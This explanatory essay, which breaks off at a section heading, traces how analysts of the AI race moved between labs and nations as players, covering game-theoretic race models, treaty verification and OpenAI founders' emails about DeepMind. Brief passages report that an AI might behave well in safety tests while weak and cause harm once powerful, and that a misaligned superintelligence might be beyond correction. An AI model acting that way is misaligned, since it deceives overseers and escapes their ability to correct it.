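# From rival labs to rival nations: how analysis of the AI race changed its players

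## What a race model is, and how firms and states differ as racers

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The competitors include companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and governments, chiefly those of the United States and China. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two simultaneous races, one among roughly five companies and one between the two superpowers.

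Economists, philosophers and security researchers study the AI race with race models, which are simplified descriptions, often mathematical, of who is competing, what each competitor can do and what each stands to gain or lose. Anyone who builds such a model has to choose its unit of analysis, the kind of actor that counts as a player, which may be a team, a firm or a state. In ordinary argument, people switch units without noticing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that in the familiar claim "if we don't build it, they will", "they" could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. A judge can order the three companies to stop, but not China, which has nuclear weapons.

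### What the racers want and what could go wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Researchers set the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent on tests adapted from psychological tests for people. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, requires a system that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Either definition usually works in a race model, because either provides the finish line that the model needs somebody to cross first.

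Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. It could arrive soon after AGI through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes very fast. An AI system helps engineers design its successor, which is better at the same job, and each round takes less time than the last. The loop could improve software alone, or chips and chip factories as well. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

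An intelligence explosion would matter to a race because it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If progress speeds up, a project that starts only slightly behind may be far weaker than the leader when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the world.

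How believable this is depends partly on who the leader is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a dissent for the same reading group, observed that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a head start usually loses it to larger ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. But a country that produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a little more than a threefold jump to outproduce everyone else combined.

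Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. People can find and fix this fault in a weak system, but a misaligned superintelligence might be beyond correction, in which case no human racer wins. Rendall and colleagues identify this as the new danger in an AI race, since states in earlier arms races already had to worry about falling behind or entering a war by accident.

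Guarding against misalignment takes staff, computing power and time that a racer could use to go faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a certain number, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

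This reasoning applies to a government as much as to a company, if the government believes that the first to finish will win everything. Firms and states differ in other parts of the model, so it helps to examine those parts one by one.

### Players, moves, payoffs and information

Game theory is the study of situations in which the result of one actor's choice depends on what others choose. A game has players, a set of moves for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each player finds each outcome. The modeller also has to specify each player's information, which is what that player knows when choosing.

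In Abraham and colleagues' model, the players are two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or a conflict between great powers. The countries choose without seeing each other's choice, and they hold the same beliefs about the benefits and risks. Abraham and colleagues leave out firms because they assume that countries guide what their firms do.

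To solve a game, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with two hunters who set out after a stag and lose sight of each other. Catching the stag takes both hunters, and each gets a half worth 2. Either can give up and catch a hare alone, worth 1, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets 0. Sticking to the stag together is an equilibrium, since neither hunter gains by switching. Two sensible hunters can also get stuck in a second equilibrium, where both chase hares even though they would rather have the stag, because one who went back to the stag alone would drop from 1 to 0.

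If the payoff for deserting a loyal partner rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by deserting, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both desert and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had stayed loyal.

Much of the dispute about the AI race is over whether it resembles a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, with careful development as cooperation and rushing as defection. In a stag hunt, players who can talk beforehand may be able to reassure each other that they will cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, talking achieves nothing because each player does better by breaking a promise to cooperate, and only enforcement will make them keep it. Abraham and colleagues' model can take either form, depending on how the advantage of being first compares with the shared cost. Whether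 anyone can enforce a promise depends a good deal on who the players are.

### Moves open to states and closed to firms

A government can take over a project on its own territory, whereas a lab can take over a rival only by buying it, which requires the agreement of the rival's owners and the regulators. Bostrom expected that large powers, if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, might monitor the projects involved or seize control of them. Big projects would be easy to monitor, but small ones that had been secret from the start would be much harder. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to lose its assets by force than to get away with taking the rest of the world's.

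Intelligence services give states a second route, which is to steal a rival's model. What a trained AI model has learned is stored in numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. One member of Grace's reading group compared this with nuclear technology. A country that cheats on a nuclear-sharing project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while a country that cheats on an AI project may need only some stolen thumb drives. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model. Companies copy each other too. Ferguson cites Anthropic's complaint that Chinese firms extract American innovations through "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another. But managers risk prosecution if their firm breaks into a competitor's servers, whereas such break-ins are part of a spy agency's ordinary work.

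States can also attack each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China in which each country can sabotage the other, and later versions of the model add pre-emptive strikes. In the one-round game, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model have no comparable move and can endanger one another only by being careless.

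A government can cut off a rival's supplies without attacking it. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, nearly all of which are made in Taiwan. Ferguson argues that China's most obvious reply would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports rather than by invasion or blockade. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The ruling is one person's judgement and is weak evidence of the real odds, but it shows how a dispute over components can turn into a military crisis when the players have armies.

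A government can also sign a treaty to limit AI development and then impose the limit on every company in its jurisdiction, including those that never agreed to it. Enforcement between governments is much weaker, since no court can compel the United States or China to obey. Each would have to rely on verification (checks that the other is keeping its word) and the threat of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

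A state outlasts its leaders, and in game theory a long life can make cooperation easier. Players who expect to meet again indefinitely can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats today loses the other side's trust in every later round. Abraham and colleagues add a complication specific to this race, which is that AGI arrives only once and its arrival ends their game. The more likely a player thinks it is that the current round is the last, the less reason it has to cooperate. States also change governments, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's commitments.

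Finally, the winner's political system matters more when the racers are states. If Google beats OpenAI, customers deal with a different supplier under the same laws, whereas the rulers of a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage might decide what laws other countries live under. In a May 2026 statement that Ferguson quotes, Anthropic called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party". In a race model, such a belief lowers the payoff for coming second, which makes slowing down for safety seem riskier.

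### What holds a firm back

A firm races under a government's laws, and how much they restrain it varies from year to year. In June 2026, Ferguson left regulation off his list of constraints on the American companies because the federal government had chosen not to regulate AI. But the government could reverse that choice, and the companies could influence it only by lobbying.

Money is a tighter limit for now. Ferguson considers a case in which the big technology companies invest $9 trillion over five years. A 10 per cent return would require $900 billion in annual profit, which he estimates would take $2.7 trillion in annual revenue. If investors stop believing that companies can earn this much, a company has to slow down, whatever its executives think about the race. A government, by contrast, can raise taxes or decide that national security justifies a loss.

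Antitrust law limits what firms can promise each other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. Such a commitment is legally simple when one firm makes it alone, but when several rivals agree to hold back a product, competition authorities may treat the agreement as a cartel, even if the motive is safety. A jointly owned insurance company would look less like a cartel. Comments from specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include the idea that developers could set one up and use it to police one another and fund shared safety research. The comments express less certainty about the international level, where the members of such a group would be governments.

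### The order in which analysts chose their players

Some of the earliest papers on the AI race, from 2009 to 2011, were already about states. The best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), simply calls its players "teams". Later work focused on companies, and then on states again. Readers have also recast the players in old models. Twelve years after the 2013 model appeared, Abraham and colleagues summarised it as a study of how countries choose their safety precautions.

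## 2009 to 2014: early analyses with states, then a model with unnamed teams

By 2009, several writers had urged governments to slow research on human-level AI to allow time to make it safe. Enthusiasts for the technology answered that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some cited the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. The first of these papers, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons and so how far the precedent applies. The players in this argument are governments, because companies have no power to regulate.

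In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion was technically possible, the most likely thing to prevent it was a lack of will. People might choose not to build such systems, or somebody might stop those who tried. He called such obstacles "motivational defeaters". When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, they asked whether the American military or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level or more advanced AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, since stopping the work at home would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. On this reasoning, a Chinese system would carry far greater risks for the United States than an American one would.

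Chalmers's account of the conversation is weak evidence of what the US government would do, because it appears in a footnote and mentions China only as an example. He also wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, so nobody at West Point was describing a decision they expected to face soon. But a government that accepts everything critics say about the dangers need only believe that a rival's success would be worse to press on.

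### What a lead of a few months would be worth

In 2011 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong took up Chalmers's point in an extended abstract for the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, and Armstrong was at InhibOx, a drug-discovery company. They agreed that humanity might have good reason to hold back, but argued that an arms race could give each state an incentive to continue even with very dangerous research.

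Shulman and Armstrong worried less about robot weapons than about an intelligence explosion, which would speed up the development of every later weapon. A country that falls a little behind in drones can still defend itself with older arms, including nuclear ones. But if an intelligence explosion made research, for illustration, a hundred times faster, a rival six months behind would soon be fifty years behind in technology, and would stay far behind until its own intelligence explosion began. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of many generations was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power than any single improvement in weapons.

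The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a state could be months ahead of its rivals in AI. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union needed four years to follow the United States even though its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain needed seven although it had taken part in the project. The United States could have kept its monopoly after 1949 only with great expense and loss of life. Shulman and Armstrong expected that the first state to have an intelligence explosion could keep its monopoly with much less of both. States that distrusted their rivals with such power, or wanted it for themselves, would therefore push AI research hard and try to bring the most capable systems under government control.

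The nuclear dates show that long leads can happen, but they do not settle how long a lead in AI would last, because a thief can use a stolen model much sooner than stolen bomb designs. Shulman and Armstrong left open, for their full paper, how a leader's own growth would balance against the spread of its technology.

Their second difference from the nuclear race is the danger of accidents during development. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, and a formal analysis after the tests confirmed it. The leaders of the 1940s therefore never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk of human extinction to get a decisive weapon, so their conduct is weak evidence of how leaders would make that choice.

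Shulman and Armstrong saw a real chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. A system with almost any goal can pursue it better with more resources and better defences against attack, so it might behave well in safety tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful. A state could reduce the danger by taking precautions, but several of them would slow its work. More computing power, for instance, lets AI systems think faster or run in more copies, but people then cannot follow what they are doing. The winner would get the benefits of being first, while an accident would threaten everyone. Shulman and Armstrong added that the powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk were most likely to take the lead, so the leader might misjudge the danger even if most governments judged it correctly.

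### More to gain from a treaty, and more trouble checking it

If all this is right, states should want an AI treaty more than they ever wanted nuclear ones. A new nuclear power is a limited threat to its neighbours, because deterrence has been stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. But a state that set off an intelligence explosion would put every other state at risk of an accident or military domination. A treaty could slow the race, require better precautions and share the benefits among all the powers.

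Shulman and Armstrong also explained why such an agreement would be harder to reach and keep. AI has enormous civilian value, so a ban would mean giving up better medicine and higher incomes to avoid a distant and uncertain danger. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both all over each country. Other states can punish a country caught building nuclear bombs, but one that had secretly carried out an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

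Other writers of the time were at least as gloomy. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. It also cites Ted Greenwood's 1986 review of nuclear arms control, which found no agreement that had stopped the United States from making a technical advance it wanted and was able to make at the time. Greenwood allowed one possible exception on the Soviet side, the SALT II treaty's limits on warheads for existing missiles. Tomasik, however, counts the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes.

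In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the online discussion of Tomasik's essay, the economist James Miller quoted his book *Singularity Rising*. Miller described nations in a prisoner's dilemma, where they might see the danger of haste, badly want an agreement and still fail to get one. In one imagined scene, an American president considers letting China and the United States monitor each other's AI programmes, but drops the idea because each country would show the other a fake programme and keep the real one secret. The Chinese programme in this scene has only twenty software engineers. Another participant mentioned that Shulman's paper had suggested lie detectors as a means of verification, but doubted that governments would accept them.

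The argument about hidden programmes has weakened since then, because the most capable models now need large numbers of specialised chips. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted a treaty that relies on this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also cover any cluster of computers with the capacity of 16 or more H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Computing hardware has become the kind of identifiable input that Shulman and Armstrong thought AI lacked. But 16 of these chips fit into two ordinary servers, so inspectors would still have to search for very small installations, and the monitoring would be nearly as intrusive as the 2011 abstract predicted.

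Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that a victory by some powers could solve the verification problem. Early AI systems might give those powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, and they could then enforce safety rules on everybody and take the remaining steps slowly. Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent, and they named permanent totalitarianism as one possible result.

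### The states become teams

A reader of the 2011 abstract asked in a comment whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM and the Blue Brain project, an attempt to simulate a brain on an IBM supercomputer. According to the abstract, the full paper would include a mathematical model in which the risk of an accident would depend on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development times, how much speed a competitor can gain by taking more risk, and how strongly each one wants to be first with safe AI.

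*Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model that Shulman and Armstrong wrote with Bostrom, has close counterparts to all four. But its players are "teams", a word that Armstrong and colleagues never define.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling *µ*. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The outcome depends only on that team's safety level *s*, because its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

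The ceiling *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team gains at most one point by abandoning every precaution. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, even the weakest team can win by cutting corners.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams and is the same for every team. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, which they suggest teams might reach by repeatedly lowering their precautions slightly in response to one another.

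In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of the *n* teams chooses the same safety level and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *se* to it, because with probability *s* the AI succeeds either way, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

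*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

and a disaster risk of 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is as large as *en* or larger, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

The derivation also explains why a race with more teams is more dangerous. The gain from cutting corners is the same for any number of teams, but the loss shrinks as *n* grows. A team with many rivals will probably lose if it doesn't cut corners, so by cutting them it risks only a victory it was unlikely to win.

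**Private information.** When each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risk than strong ones. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if that fraction is more than 1. The most capable team always wins, and for *µ* below *en* − *e* + 1 the disaster risk is

1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

**Public information.** If everybody knows everybody's capability, what matters is the gap *∆* between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than *∆* below the leader's. Say that the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could win only with a safety level under 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or exactly 0.2, so the runner-up stays put. In general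 the leader can afford a safety level of *∆*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *µ* is below *e*, the disaster risk is

1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is zero when no team knows any team's capability, about 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and about 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. At high *µ*, where skill matters a great deal, private information is safer than public information because the winner is reckless only if all the teams happen to be weak. With public information, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability. At low *µ* and low enmity, public information can be safer.

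Later models qualify this. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites two studies. In one, a racer that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, so accurate knowledge would lower the risk. In the other, a racer that finds itself far behind gives up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, an analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia of whether competing firms can slow down together. According to the analysis, a successful slowdown depends on trust and transparency.

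The results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model cannot make agreements. A team that learns of a rival's progress can only decide how many precautions to drop. If teams can promise to slow down, each can use the same news to check that the others are doing so. Armstrong and colleagues warned in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. States face a serious difficulty here, because the inspections that an AI treaty needs would also reveal how close the race is. If the treaty then broke down, its former members would be racing with public information about each other's progress.

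### Five teams or two

The formulas apply to any sort of team, whether labs or states. Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for AI races but thought it would suit other technology races too. Their list of ways to reduce enmity includes building trust "between nations and groups", so they evidently meant the model to cover governments.

A race between governments would probably have fewer players than one between companies. Tomasik thought it could easily be preferable to a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, for whom compromise might be impossible. But governments may also be more hostile to one another than companies are, and in the model, greater hostility makes the race more dangerous, as adding players does.

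The table compares five teams whose enmity is 0.5, as a stand-in for rival labs, with two teams whose enmity is 1, as a stand-in for rival superpowers. It uses *µ* = 0.5, which makes recklessness a powerful way to get ahead. The last row shows two teams that are no more hostile than the five.

| Disaster risk at *µ* = 0.5 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
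| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With no information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 80 to 50 per cent if enmity stays the same, but doubling the enmity brings it back up to 75 per cent. With public information, doubling the enmity cancels the gain completely. This is because the gap between the top two teams is on average twice as large with two teams as with five. The leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, so when both double, the changes cancel.

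With no information, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams. This gives a rough test of Tomasik's view. Replacing twelve developers with two governments lowers the risk unless enmity becomes at least six times as great. That would be a large increase if the developers already dislike each other, but a small one if they are nearly indifferent to who wins. Nobody has measured enmity in either kind of race, so the table shows how the two effects trade off but does not estimate the actual danger.

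The rule that fewer teams are safer has an exception. With private information and a high *µ*, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At enmity 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still advised encouraging groups to merge, since splitting teams up would help only in very specific circumstances. Companies can merge by contract, but governments would need a treaty to merge their AI projects, and treaties raise problems of trust.

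### What the teams cannot do

Each team in the model decides only how much safety to give up. It cannot steal a rival's work, because capabilities are set at random at the start and never change. It also cannot take over another team, so the number of teams, *n*, never falls during the race, whereas a real government might merge five labs on its territory into one national project.

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model also cannot attack each other. In another of Miller's scenes, the president orders the bombing of Chinese AI laboratories because they are on course to finish a few months ahead. A team in the same position in the model could only drop its own precautions. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, says that a race between governments could also increase global instability and make war between great powers more likely. The model counts only an AI disaster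 as a catastrophe, so its results would not include a war over AI.

Armstrong and colleagues discuss treaties but do not model how anyone would make or enforce one. They suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium when the situation is particularly dangerous, such as when *µ* is low.

Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, which would mean a team preferred a disaster to a rival's triumph. It is hard to imagine company directors feeling this way about a competitor. The attitude is at least familiar between states, since some Western anti-communists in the Cold War adopted the slogan "better dead than red". Applying the 2013 results to governments assumes that no government thinks this way, and that each feels the same enmity towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues named unequal enmities as a possible refinement, and this would matter for a country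 such as the United States, which has both allies and rivals in AI.

### Bostrom's case for collaboration, and Brundage's reply

Bostrom brought the race model to a much larger audience in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He argued that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances. Grace's online reading group reached his section on collaboration in March 2015, and *Superintelligence 28* contains the group's summary and a reply by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher.

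The summary points out that he oddly described safety precautions as a penalty on a team's performance, as if they had no benefit. If they had none, no team would take them, even without rivals. The argument works only because the winner has to live with the result. A team that takes no precautions may win and end up with a worthless world, so it will often accept a smaller chance of winning in return for a better outcome if it does. This is why teams in the 2013 model usually keep some precautions, and drop them entirely only when capability hardly matters.

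Bostrom expected that if the projects worked together, they would take more care and progress more slowly, giving everyone more time to respond. They would also do less damage by fighting over the race, and they could share ideas about safety. Tomasik objected to the last point, arguing that rivals who stop sharing ideas about safety also stop sharing ideas about capability. Secrecy between competitors might then slow AI down as well as make it less safe, and he could not tell which effect would be larger.

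Collaboration should also spread the gains more fairly, and Bostrom thought rivals might accept this more readily than one would expect. People usually benefit less from each extra unit of wealth, so a party that expects vast riches loses little by sharing them. The argument may weaken if future wealth can buy extra years of life, since people might keep wanting more years long after they had enough entertainment.

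Bostrom argued that the best time to agree is early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, but few people think the matter important then. He therefore proposed that people begin with a statement of purpose, which he called the common good principle. Under this principle, anyone who builds a superintelligence should do so for everybody's benefit and be guided by widely held moral ideals. One member of the reading group replied that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would then decline to share it. The 2013 model supports this objection, because a statement of purpose has no effect in the model unless it lowers enmity.

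Bostrom considered isolating a joint international project almost completely from the outside world, a level of security that would be barely feasible. A software developer in the group doubted that such a project could produce good software. In his experience, the best programs come from small teams whose members know each other well and work in one office. He suggested that a single team write the code while outside teams check it for faults, which would give the other parties some oversight without putting them all in the same building.

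Brundage agreed with much of the chapter but thought many of its proposals depended on AI being easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. If progress comes in a long series of small steps, a highly secretive international effort makes less sense. He also wanted to know what kind of AI people meant, since the need for collaboration and its urgency would depend on that.

Brundage mainly objected to the trade-off at the centre of the model. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, and he was not convinced that this held in practice. Customers might reward careful companies, many AI researchers seemed to care about safety, and a system that works closely with people for long periods might have to be safe to be useful. A better AI firm could then invest heavily in safety out of self-interest. Another member replied that these incentives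 would help without anyone's intervention, so analysts should concentrate on cases where incentives discourage safety. That is a fair reply about where to direct effort, but it does not make the model's forecasts reliable if safety and capability often go together. Brundage's examples also come mostly from the market. A secret military programme has no customers to lose, so his objection is stronger for companies than for states.

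He thought the simple model probably could not fit reality well, and valued it mainly for exposing assumptions and inspiring richer models. He wrote that AI was already in an arms race. Such races could come from competition between firms, government research for national security, or complicated mixtures of the two. He called for more study of how AI development, national security and the world market affect one another.

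## 2014 to 2017: the race between DeepMind and OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory working towards general AI, in 2014. By 2017, many people who worried about an AI race saw it as a contest between DeepMind and a newer lab, OpenAI. OpenAI's founders saw it that way too, for reasons found in their private emails.

The emails became public because the founders fell out. Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission. The case ended in May 2026 without settling what the founders had intended. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk vowed to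 appeal. Some of the emails come from court filings, and OpenAI (2024) published others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to argue its side. Both sides had reasons to choose emails that helped them, but the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so they are good evidence of whom the founders feared at the time.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). Chalmers had heard the same reasoning at West Point, applied to a foreign power instead of Google.

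Altman asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He had in mind a non-profit employing many of the top 50 or so researchers, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a government programme. Government's only role would be regulation, which he promised to support. A month later he suggested that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear.

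OpenAI opened that December and competed on funding and pay. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because he thought the smaller sum would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, so OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He had earlier suggested naming OpenAI "Freemind" to mark the contrast, Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports. Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating such a mind would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate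 competitors than underestimate them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

Musk also had a personal reason to distrust Google. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he told the jury that Google co-founder Larry Page had once called him a speciesist for putting human survival first. This is Musk's side of an old quarrel, but it helps explain why he took a rival company's success so seriously. In the 2013 model's terms, his enmity towards DeepMind was high, although DeepMind and OpenAI were both private projects in friendly countries.

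### Computing power, and a government project with no date

Companies also looked like the likely competitors because they owned the computers, as Sutskever explained to Musk in June 2017. In the past, a large cluster let a lab run more experiments but did not make any single experiment much faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, and a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times as large to compete.

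In July, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He also thought that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. A large government could easily have paid for that, but he compared OpenAI only with other companies.

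Nine days later, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. He therefore saw China more as a thief of OpenAI's work than as a competitor with its own laboratories. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed that OpenAI should change course and listed three stages in an email that OpenAI has since published. OpenAI would remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018. The third stage was "Government project (when: ??)".

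So at least one founder expected a state to get involved eventually. But Brockman did not explain what a government project would be, and the founders spent the next two months negotiating over shares and board seats.

### The dictator they feared

Musk wanted a majority of the shares in the new company. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. With sixteen directors, he would have about a quarter of the influence.

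On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they had been wrong to go along with the proposed structure. They said it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whereas OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and said they shared that fear. It therefore made no sense, they argued, to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He left the board in February 2018.

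In these emails, the feared winner is either a company (Google) or a man (Hassabis or Musk). Altman's testimony in 2026 fits the same pattern. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that he told the court Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but the worry he described was about a family's power, whereas later writers worried about a country's political system. Sutskever and Brockman did not discuss how any government would respond if a private citizen came close to controlling AGI. Christiano had thought that a dominant firm would probably have its assets seized by force, and a single owner would be at least as vulnerable.

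### What people concluded from a race between labs

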